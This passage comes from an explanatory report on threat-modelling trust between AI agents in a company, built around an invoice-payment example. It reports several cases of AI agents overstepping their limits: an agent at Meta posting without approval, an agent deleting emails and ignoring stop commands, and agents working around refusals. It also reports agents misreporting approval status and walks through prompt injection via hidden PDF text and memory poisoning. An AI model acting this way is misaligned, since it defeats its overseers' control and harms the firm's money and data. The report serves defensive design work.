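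When the summarising model was not instructed to track sources, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to an unauthorised action in 93.3% of the synthetic cases. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded less often, but the summaries still disguised the source at least 95.8% of the time. All six models that wrote the memories were small, open models, so the rates may be lower for stronger ones.

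Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose that a claim in memory should never have more authority than the least trusted source supporting it. The platform stores the source in a separate field that the model cannot write to. A memory from a web page can still help the agent answer a question, but it can't justify a purchase or password change without a recorded confirmation from the user. No unauthorised high-risk action passed this check in their tests, but that result was guaranteed because the tests counted only unconfirmed high-risk actions as attacks, and the check blocks those actions. The check would not protect a platform that recorded the wrong source.

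Labels are also useful when there is no attacker. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that shared memory can contaminate one user's work with another's. If Maria tells a shared assistant that her department pays on the first of the month, the assistant may later treat this as company policy. A label naming Maria as the source would let the software restrict that memory to her requests.

### How a possible discount became an approved one

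The provenance of an approval is particularly easy to lose, because "she supports it" and "she approved it" may differ by only one word. Ma and colleagues tested this in *EAIR* with a simulated sales team whose agents pass a customer's discount request from one role to the next. In one run, a meeting transcript recorded that a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount. The pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary dropped that limitation, the customer database (CRM) recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the company had approved the discount.

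In 38 of 150 runs (25.3%), the final email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. All ten models made this error, at rates from 6.7% for Grok 4.3 to 60% for DeepSeek V3.2.

The most common place for the first error was the CRM's status field, in 41 runs. The first summary of the deal misstated the decision in only three of 146 cases, but in 137 it misrepresented whether somebody had verified, reported or merely assumed its claims. So the agents tended to misreport the basis for a claim before they misreported the decision itself. A status field may make this more likely if it offers only options such as "pending", "reviewed" or "approved", with no way to record that one manager likes the idea.

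Later steps caught 60 of the 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer. This makes the workflow less fragile than the handoff errors alone suggest, though a company probably wouldn't want to rely on catching only five errors in eight. The repair to the workflow still left three of 20 new emails wrong, whereas the repairs for the other four risks in Ma and colleagues' tests eliminated the original failure in their retests.

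In a safer design, only the approval system could set the status to "approved", and the email would take its wording from that record rather than from a model. An agent could still describe the discount badly, but it couldn't change the discount's status to approved.

### Several agents repeating one source

A finance manager may be reassured when three agents agree on an account number, even if two of them are only repeating what the assistant agent read in the PDF. Ma and colleagues call this false corroboration. In their example, the procurement, product and finance departments each file a favourable review citing the same dashboard, and the approval records three independent confirmations. They define the risk but do not test how often it occurs.

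Treating agents that repeat one source as independent sources can greatly understate the risk of error. Suppose any one source has a 10% chance of giving a wrong account number. Three independent sources would all be wrong 0.1% of the time (0.1³), but three agents repeating one source would all be wrong 10% of the time.

Provenance labels list the original documents behind each claim, so software can count sources instead of agents. The payments system could require at least two documents from parties that don't control each other. The supplier's PDF and website would count as one source, just as two signers who share a weakness count as one in the authority cut. The count still depends on the agents reading the documents correctly.

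### A signature does not make a claim true

Telling an agent that a message is authentic can make it more likely to act on the message, even when the message is false. In one study, Zhu and colleagues gave agents claims such as "the expense is approved", some with an authenticated delegation attached. When the claim was false, the delegation raised the share of cases in which the agent chose the protected action by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron 3 Super. It raised reliance on true claims by similar amounts, and the gap between true and false claims never exceeded 4.2 points in either direction.

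The agents could not have told the true claims from the false ones, because each true claim had a false counterpart with identical wording and only a hidden record distinguished them. The study shows that these two models treated credentials as a reason to act, even though the credentials contained no information about whether the claim was correct. It doesn't show that models are bad at spotting lies.

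That treatment combined a verified identity with delegated authority. A second study, with 60 tasks and three models, tested a label giving only the source's identity. With or without the label, Claude never acted on a false claim, and Llama 4 Maverick acted on false claims 98.3% of the time. For Nemotron, the label reduced action on false claims from 50% to zero, but it also reduced action on true claims by 56.7 percentage points, so the change does not show better judgement. Irrelevant metadata in the same format led Nemotron to act in 83.3% of cases, whether the claim was true or false. Models respond to such labels too unpredictably for a company to rely on them as a control, which is another reason to leave the labels to the enforcement software.

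A valid signature proves where a message came from and that it wasn't altered, but not that its contents are true. If a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox, the supplier's genuine mail system can sign the criminal's fraudulent emails. A company that receives an account number in a signed email still has to check it against a source that the sender doesn't control.

### Logs that show tampering

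Investigators need provenance that survives until after the harm, possibly in the face of somebody who wants to erase it. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, ‖ means "followed by", and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint. If someone changes the account number in entry 2, h₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint.

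Unlike a macaroon's chain, the log's chain of fingerprints uses no secret key, so an attacker who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute every fingerprint. To detect this, the company has to copy the latest fingerprint regularly to a separate system that the log's administrators cannot alter. If it does so every ten minutes, an attacker can remove at most the last ten minutes of entries without leaving a mismatch.

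Agents should have no write access to any of this. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log records. In the earlier example of an agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request, a hash chain would have revealed the deletion but couldn't have restored the entries.

Allowing an agent only to add entries is also dangerous, because the chain would preserve a hijacked agent's false entries along with the true ones. The enforcement point should write the log instead, recording the request it received, the labels on each value, its decision and the result. *PACE* keeps this kind of record. Its software adds blocked and completed calls but never rewrites them, so a verifier can recheck a decision without rerunning the agent. The log can also include the model's explanation of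 what it did, marked as the model's own account.

Even a complete and unaltered log contains only what passed through the monitored software, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside that boundary. A log can also be enormous and repetitive. Ma and colleagues tried using models to read 100 such records, 44 of which had a known failure. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 44. When it had to cite specific steps in a fixed format, 80 of its 81 findings pointed to real steps in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote freely. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, using the same format, found only 18 of the 44 failures.

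Investigators will find it hardest to establish why the model acted as it did. A log can show that the PDF was in the prompt before the agent changed the account number, but not that the PDF caused the change. A single rerun is weak evidence because the same prompt can lead to different actions. Investigators could instead run the recorded prompt fifty times with the PDF's hidden text and fifty times without it. If the account number changes only when the text is present, that is strong evidence that the text caused the change. This test depends on the company having recorded the whole prompt and the developer still offering that version of the model.

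## Employees' reliance on agents, and human approval

An enforcement point can refuse a payment whose account number came from a PDF, but it can't stop an employee who believes an agent's answer and changes a setting by hand. Something like this happened at Meta in March 2026.

### The Meta incident

The Information broke the story, using internal messages and an incident report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the date as 18 March, which is about when the press reports appeared. The events took place the week before:

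1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
2. An engineer asked an internal agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see it.
4. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, staff could open company and user data that they had no permission to see.

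Meta rated this SEV1, its second-highest level of severity.

Meta confirmed the incident. In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent did nothing except post an answer. Clayton also said the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access. These reassurances all come from Meta, while the report that the agent posted without approval comes from internal documents seen by The Information. Press accounts differ slightly on how long the exposure lasted; ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at over two hours.

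### Which checks could have stopped it?

A permission check that let the agent read the forum but made it ask before posting there could have kept the answer private. The engineer wanted an analysis, so posting was outside T, the set of actions the task needed, even if the engineer and the agent both had permission to post. However, The Verge points out that the engineer may have planned to post the answer anyway, in which case the same advice could have reached the same reader.

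The usual permission check would not have stopped the change that exposed the data, because an employee with valid access made it. By then the agent was no longer part of any delegation chain. To catch a mistake like this, a company has to check the change itself. Before applying it, software could list everyone who would gain access to sensitive data and require a second person's approval. An alarm for any sudden widening of access could also have shortened the two hours.

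Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. He is right about access to data, but the agent did have one permission that mattered. It could post on its own where colleagues looked for answers. Meta's trouble with agents acting without being asked also seems to have continued. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that employees feared a different agent, Muse, might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

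Clayton argued that a human could have posted the same bad advice, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had known better or done other checks. The first point is true and is a good reason to review risky changes whoever suggests them, but it is less convincing as a reason to discount the agent's role. The Verge observes that a human might have tested the advice or thought harder before sharing it. A human colleague also has a reputation to protect and may stay silent when a question is beyond them, whereas an agent can answer every question on the forum in the same assured tone.

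The second part of the defence relies too heavily on readers to notice wrong answers. People post technical questions because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to spot a mistake. A footer disclaimer doesn't help much either, since it appears under every answer, good or bad.

### When reliance is warranted

Reliance on an agent's answer is warranted when a person has good reason to think the answer is right, and that reason is strong enough given the cost of a mistake. A rough test is that a person should check an answer before acting if

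(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent is right about this kind of question, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. This assumes that the check would catch the error. Suppose the records agent is right 99% of the time about bank accounts. For the £12,400 cleaning invoice, the expected loss from not checking is £124, so it is worth spending £5 of the finance manager's time to look up the account. If the same agent names the wrong meeting room and the mistake costs £20, the expected loss is 20p and nobody should bother.

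Researchers often use a stricter idea, appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines this as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but is merely complying. That seems too strict for a company, because an employee can reasonably act on a well-tested agent's answer about a small matter without being able to judge it. The definition makes more sense for approvers, whose job is to notice when the agent is wrong.

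A company can't judge either kind of reliance from how often staff follow an agent's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures: the share of people who switch to the AI's answer, and how far people move towards it. Neither measure shows whether people should have changed their answers. A high acceptance rate could mean that the agent's advice is very good or that nobody is checking it.

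### What makes people trust an agent too much

Several things can increase people's reliance on an agent without making it more reliable. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it is competent. It can also mislead people with true statements, by leaving out a fact that would have changed their decision. An official name like "payments agent" shows at most which program sent a message. A company channel probably also increases reliance, since employees are used to getting answers there from colleagues who know the systems.

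A good record can also mislead employees if it comes from easier work than the task at hand. Suppose 95% of the questions put to an agent are routine, and it answers 98% of those correctly but only 70% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is then 96.6%. An employee who has seen that record and asks an unusual question will expect an error rate of about one in thirty, when the real rate is nearly one in three.

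In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice that an agent has been compromised. They gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with help from an agent that the researchers had compromised, for instance through a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. The participants had no real employer or money at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. But they also worked on one task at a time, whereas an employee may have several agents working at once.

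Li and colleagues think delegating a task to an agent makes people less alert to deception. People may ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but after giving an agent a job they mostly want to know whether it is finished. Security training built around suspicious emails may therefore do little to prepare staff for a compromised agent.

Expertise offers limited protection against misplaced trust in agents. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews evidence that novices follow bad advice too readily while experts tend to dismiss good advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, are more likely to ignore correct advice that contradicts their first diagnosis. Li and colleagues found that technical experts were sometimes more easily deceived than other people, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. These findings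 may differ because the radiologists had already formed their own view, while people who delegate a task have not. If so, asking reviewers to write down their own answer before they open the agent's might help with important decisions, though it would remove much of the time saved.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, security warnings often raised people's trust in the agent, apparently because they made it look transparent. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made checking easy. Unlike a footer such as the one at Meta, a notice saying "this change would let 4,000 more people read user data", with a link to the list, would do both.

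### What an approver must see and be able to judge

Many companies respond to these problems by having a person approve what an agent does. This works only if the person can see what is wrong with a bad request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows how an ordinary approval prompt can hide the problem. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Injected text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the prompt does not mention the raw rows.

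Hossain and colleagues conclude that the screen should show four things:

- the user's original instruction, word for word
- the exact action that will run, taken from the system's own record and not from the agent's description
- the combined effect of that action and the steps before it, in one statement
- links to the evidence for that statement, with any gaps marked as gaps

For the cleaning invoice, the finance manager would see Maria's request, the exact amount and account number, and a statement such as "This account number came from the supplier's PDF and differs from the one on file". The approval should also become invalid if the agent later changes the account number.

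The researchers tested the idea on 80 volunteers, who each made twelve decisions using one of four screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
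| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Stating the combined effect therefore looks promising but may not have helped. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

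Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half of all requests were unsafe. Unsafe requests would be a tiny proportion of those at work. If one in a thousand were unsafe and approvers behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 140 legitimate requests for every thousand and still approve the unsafe one almost a quarter of the time. In practice, they would probably learn that their refusals are nearly always mistakes and refuse fewer requests.

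Information also has to reach somebody who can judge it. The finance manager can compare two account numbers, but she doesn't know whether the cleaners came, while Maria does. It would be better to ask Maria to confirm the work and the finance manager to release the money than to ask either of them to approve "the invoice". Both need enough time to check, and must be free to refuse without being blamed for the delay.

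### Consent fatigue

NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares the problem to an attack on login systems that send a notification to the user's phone, in which the attacker keeps triggering notifications until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can create the same habit without an attacker. The approvals then also lose their value as evidence of accountability, because the log records a person's agreement to something they never considered.

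The best published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

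An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Human testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. A company that used both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, which suggests that a tired human adds almost nothing to a decent automatic check.

The human result deserves somewhat less weight because the testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs, and because Anthropic published the study to justify changing its product's default. Real developers may do better, but it is hard to believe they do well when so many of them avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

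Other evidence suggests why people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information (some reports involved both). For example, an agent might ask permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code is in the file to run. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were also frustrated that agents look for another route after a refusal. One had refused several requests and could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the boundary. A refusal should therefore cover the outcome as well as the command, and software should enforce it.

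### Every step, a plan, or only the irreversible actions

A company can reduce the number of prompts by asking people to approve different things. For the cleaning invoice, the main choices are:

| A person approves | What they would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Each file opened, query sent and payment requested | People stop reading |
| A plan in advance | "Check invoice 881 against the order, then pay £12,400 to the account on file" | The plan can't cover what the agent finds later |
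| Only irreversible actions | The release of the money | Earlier steps may already have caused the harm or hidden it |

Approving every step gives a person the most chances to intervene, and one experiment partly supports the practice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. When a model reviewed the actions first and sent only some to the person, people blocked 53.9%, with 10 prompts instead of 18. But 18 prompts in one short session is few, and Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50.

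A third group in Yan's study set general rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 39.6%. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they were more lenient than the first group, but they may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Some of the actions were also fairly welcome, and all 31 people asked about an unrequested call to the airport agreed to it. Still, a company shouldn't assume that rules will protect staff who mostly choose "ask".

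Approving a specific plan is different from setting general rules, and people do seem to read plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste or technique rather than safety, but they show that people are paying attention. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. The enforcement point has to hold the agent to the approved plan, for example by refusing a payment to any account the plan doesn't name. Otherwise the person has only approved the agent's description of what it would do. Like CaMeL's programs, plans suit predictable jobs such as paying an invoice better than open-ended ones.

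Asking only about irreversible actions keeps prompts rare enough that people might read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for such actions. However, deciding which actions are irreversible is harder than it seems. The Meta employee could reverse the change to the access settings, but a colleague would still know anything they had read in the meantime. Software may also misclassify an action. When Yan used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

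For most company work, it seems best for a person to approve a short plan, for software to enforce it, and for the agent to ask again only when it needs to leave the plan or do something the company can't undo. The software must issue the request for permission, rather than leaving it to an instruction in the prompt. In February, Summer Yue, who leads safety work in Meta's AI division, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted emails from Yue's inbox and ignored commands to stop.

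The company should also test whether its approvers catch anything. It could occasionally send the finance manager a false invoice, with the payments system set to refuse it whatever she decides. If she approves four out of five of these invoices, the company should stop counting her approval as a control and put its effort into automatic checks.

### When the agent defers to the person

Agents also rely on people, and may trust the wrong things about them. Ma and colleagues tested this in *EAIR* with a simulated 47-minute payments outage. An internal software change had caused the outage by cutting the number of available database connections from 200 to 20, but somebody in the company blamed an outside vendor. A reviewing agent had to write the official account. Logs showing the true cause were available, but the agent had to choose to open them.

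Agents endorsed the claim blaming the vendor in 1.7% of runs when an intern made it, and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The 20.0% is an average across ten models. With the vice-president, four of them never blamed the vendor, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning did so in two-thirds of its runs.

Agents facing the vice-president opened fewer records and made more errors in their private assessments, which they wrote separately from the official account. So at least some of them had looked less and come to believe the claim, rather than finding the truth and suppressing it.

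A smaller test of 48 runs tried to separate the effect of the reporter's title from the effect of the reporter's power. Giving the reporter power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title of vice-president didn't raise it. With so few runs, the effect of power could still be chance (p = 0.07). The simulation also penalised investigation, because opening a restricted record used 20 minutes of a 30-minute deadline and, if the reporter had power, added to the reviewer's "career risk". The text about career risk may have changed what the agent did, even though an agent has no career to lose. A company that writes hierarchy and consequences into its agents' prompts, perhaps to make them more diligent, could end up with agents that investigate less.

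Employees may treat the agent's report as a check on what their seniors say. If a director tells the records agent that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent repeats it as a finding, the finance manager receives false corroboration, because both statements come from the director. Ma and colleagues repaired their workflow by requiring an independent comparison with the evidence before anything entered the official record, and no false attribution got through in 20 new runs. The equivalent for the supplier's account is to confirm the change with the supplier, using contact details already on file, whoever reported it. The checking agent's prompt can omit the director's rank, just as it can omit the labels on sub-agents.

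## Building a threat model for internal agent trust

Confirming a supplier's new bank account by phone protects every payment the payments agent makes, but the staff who make these calls may never have heard of the agent. They might stop calling to save time, unaware that the agent automatically pays out thousands of pounds a day in reliance on this check. A threat model records such dependencies in one document, so that the company can test them and notice when a check is no longer being done.

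### What the document must state

The document needs twelve parts, shown here with sample entries for the invoice example.

| Part | What it must state | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and owners | Each agent's owner, deputy owner, model version, prompt and tools | Payments agent, owned by the head of finance systems |
| Trust relationships | Who relies on whom, and for what | The payments agent relies on the assistant agent for the invoice number |
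| Assets | What the company could lose | Money, supplier prices, Maria's email |
| Sources of failure | Who or what could cause the loss, including honest mistakes | A supplier's PDF; a curious colleague; a misread order |
| Assumptions | What must be true for each control to work | Only the enforcement point can log in to the payments system |
| Delegation rules | What people may delegate, how far it may pass and when it ends | Each grant covers one invoice for the requester's own order |
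| Identity and provenance | What a request must prove about its sender, its requester and the source of its details | Account numbers must come from the supplier database |
| Boundaries and checks | Where requests or data need a check, and what performs it | Between the assistant and payments agents, software checks the grant |
| Human approval | Who approves what, and what they see | The finance manager approves payments above £10,000 |
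| Detection and revocation | What raises an alarm, who responds and how quickly they can stop the agent | Three refused payments in an hour suspend the agent |
| Tests | How the company checks each assumption, and what counts as a pass | A copied token fails on every other machine |
| Accepted risk | What could still go wrong, the likely cost, who accepted it and until when | An inflated price on a genuine order; head of finance; until June |

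The assets should include availability, the company's ability to get its work done. The OpenID Foundation group warns that an attacker can use up an agent's computing budget by trapping it in an endless loop of tool calls. If the agent pays suppliers and the finance team has forgotten how to do so by hand, the attack also stops the payments.

People tend to leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to state. Dantuluri and Sundi set a good example by stating theirs before they list any threats. They also set testable goals, such as promptly revoking a compromised agent's authority. Their goals all concern what agents do, so a system could meet them and still mislead the finance manager. A company should add a goal about what people do, such as that nobody releases money based only on an agent's statement.

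### What existing methods supply and omit

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is probably the best-known method for finding threats in software. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A reviewer diagrams the system and checks for all six threats wherever data crosses a trust boundary. For the assistant agent's payment request, spoofing would mean another program sending it, tampering would mean somebody altering it on the way, and repudiation would mean Maria denying that she asked. STRIDE works well for credentials and messages in transit. It is weaker on messages that are false but authentic, unaltered and authorised, and it has no category for a manager believing such a message.

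OWASP's agentic lists come closer to these problems. OWASP (2025) published the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* on 9 December 2025, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues updated a longer taxonomy, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, to version 1.1 at the same time. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies that taxonomy to groups of agents.

Two of OWASP's scenarios closely resemble the invoice example. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an assistant that tells a finance operator a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment. Auth0, which sells login software, summarises another scenario, in which a poisoned invoice leads a finance assistant to recommend an urgent payment to the attacker's bank. The audit record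 then shows only that a person approved the payment.

These lists help a reviewer recognise threats, but they can't show which of a company's agents rely on each other. They also mostly describe attacks. Sotiropoulos defines the abuse of people's trust in agents as something attackers do, which would exclude the wrong answer at Meta. The entry on cascading failures is broader, since it covers "a single fault or malicious event".

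MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker might have at each stage, such as stealing credentials or moving to another system. Each technique has a maturity rating of feasible, demonstrated or realised. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with banks, security firms and other companies helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. The project also introduced monthly releases and a filter for maturity.

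ATLAS is the most useful of these methods for choosing realistic attacks to test, and the filter lets a small team start with the proven ones. But it describes every tactic by what "the adversary" is trying to do, so a reviewer who used only ATLAS would miss honest mistakes.

MAESTRO divides an agent system into layers and looks for threats within and between them. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced it with seven layers, which Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, has applied to a travel-booking system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June, has ten layers in three groups. Some layers cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity across the whole system. Working through the layers helps a company avoid overlooking a component, such as the service that hosts the model. The company still has to work out who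 relies on each component and for what, because one trust relationship may involve several layers.

The next table shows where a reviewer might place four failures from earlier sections. It omits MAESTRO because that framework's layers describe where a threat arises, not what kind of threat it is.

| Failure | STRIDE | OWASP agentic Top 10 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses an agent's token | Spoofing | Identity and privilege abuse | Credential access |
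| Hidden text changes an account number | Tampering, loosely | Agent goal hijack | Impact |
| An employee follows an honest wrong answer | None | Trust exploitation, loosely | None |
| Several permitted payments exceed a shared cap | None | Cascading failures, loosely | None |

A company could reasonably use STRIDE to analyse each boundary, the OWASP list to check for gaps and ATLAS to choose attacks for testing. None of them covers the last two failures well.

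### The five countries' guidance

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies covers threat modelling as well as how to design, develop, deploy and operate agents. It describes five kinds of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Several of its examples, such as an agent misunderstanding an ambiguous instruction, involve no attacker.

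The agencies recommend threat modelling before deployment and name OWASP and MITRE ATLAS as sources. They also warn that existing frameworks focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. This warning is somewhat out of date, because the agencies cite OWASP's list for language-model applications instead of its list for agentic applications, and MITRE had expanded its coverage of agents only the month before.

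Their most helpful suggestion for failures without an attacker is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. An analyst lists the commands that one part of a system can give another, then works out when each would cause harm. Releasing the cleaning payment would be harmful in these situations:

- The cleaners have not finished the work.
- The company has already paid the invoice.
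- Maria has cancelled the request.
- The price is higher than the one she agreed.

Never releasing a payment that is due would also be harmful, because the cleaners might stop coming. The analyst can find all of these harmful cases without imagining a criminal. A related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), applies the same approach to an incident that has already happened.

Some of the agencies' guidance should be applied with care. For example, they suggest having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but two agents that run the same model and read the same PDF should count as one signer.

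The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first considering whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

Many firms already go further. The OpenID Foundation group wrote in March that agents routinely send emails, execute code and make financial transactions, whereas a year earlier most uses of AI were chatbots without tools. Its members had seen agents decide insurance claims and investigate possible acquisitions. The agencies may still be right, particularly as those agents were logging in as human staff. The same group reports that worries about identity and accountability are slowing adoption in regulated industries, so some firms seem to share the agencies' caution.

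The advice is also hard to apply to a whole job. Settling an invoice includes reading an email, which is fairly harmless unless the agent can also send one. It also includes releasing money, which isn't low-risk. The same agencies recommend that several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions and that a person approve high-stakes ones. Those recommendations would have little use if agents never took part in such actions.

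A sensible compromise is to start with the level of authority the agencies advise and extend it only after the agent passes tests. The guidance supports phased deployment, including withdrawing authority after failures. The payments agent could begin by matching invoices to orders, then prepare payments for a person to release, then release payments of up to £500 itself, and only later release payments of up to £10,000. A company unwilling to test the agent should limit it to matching invoices.

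### The completed invoice example

The following threat model covers an ordinary request to pay an invoice. It assumes that each request carries a signed grant, that an enforcement point checks every tool call, and that the company caps automatic payments at £20,000 a day.

| Who trusts what | How it could fail | Worst result | Control | Assumption behind it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email system trusts the assistant agent to send as Maria | Hidden text makes the agent forward her mailbox | Everything Maria can read leaves the company | For this task, software lets the agent open one email and write only to Maria and the other agents | The agent has no other way to send data out | Try to send a marked file out by email, web link and calendar invitation |
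| The supplier database trusts the records agent's key | A colleague asks about another department's suppliers | Confidential prices spread inside the company | The database applies the requester's permissions before the model sees anything | The requester's name comes from the login system | Ask for every restricted field as a junior employee |
| The assistant agent trusts the records agent's reply | The records agent reports a match that doesn't exist | The company pays for work nobody ordered | The payments system checks the order itself | The order in the database is correct | Replace the reply with a false "match" |
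| The payments agent trusts the assistant agent's request | A hijacked assistant agent supplies a new bank account | A criminal receives the money | The payments system uses only the account on file | Staff confirm every change of account with the supplier | Put a script in control of the assistant agent; separately, request a change of account |
| The payments system trusts the payments agent's token | Somebody steals the token, or the agent makes repeated payments | £20,000 lost each day until somebody notices | A token tied to its holder; totals for each order and each day | All payments pass through one counter | Use a copied token; send many payments at once |
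| The finance manager trusts the payment summary | The summary hides unfinished work or a false claim | She releases any amount she is allowed to | Her screen shows the order, completion record and account directly from company systems | She reads the screen and feels free to refuse | Put false invoices in her queue |
| Maria trusts the report that the job is done | The agent reports a payment that failed | She reassures an unpaid supplier, or someone pays twice | The report links to the payment's status | The report is nearly always right, since few people follow the link | Run ordinary requests, including some that fail |
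| The company trusts the models to pursue what staff meant | A model works around a refusal to finish its task | Whatever the three agents' combined permissions allow | Limits, logs and the means of stopping agents are outside the models | No agent can alter or bypass them | Have a testing team try, then stop all three agents in a drill |

The completed table shows that automatic payments have a daily limit, but payments the finance manager approves do not. The company's largest possible loss therefore depends on the manager's approval, which studies of approval suggest is the least reliable control. A second approver for payments above, say, £50,000 would reduce the possible loss, provided the two approvers don't rely on the same summary.

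### A hijacked assistant agent

Suppose a criminal breaks into the cleaning firm's mailbox and sends Maria the real invoice with hidden text added to the PDF. The email comes from the firm's genuine address, so checking its sender doesn't help. Assume that the text takes complete control of the assistant agent's output. The controls then limit what the criminal can achieve:

| The hijacked agent tries to | What happens |
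|---|---|
| Send the payments agent a new account number | The payments system ignores it and uses the account on file |
| Raise the amount to £50,000 | The enforcement point refuses, because the grant stops at £12,400 |
| Say that the finance manager has approved | The payment waits, because approval must come from the approval system |
| Request payment of other invoices | The enforcement point refuses, because the grant names invoice 881 |
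| Ask for other suppliers' bank details | The database returns nothing outside Maria's grant |
| Forward Maria's mailbox | The enforcement point refuses, because this task allows no outside email |
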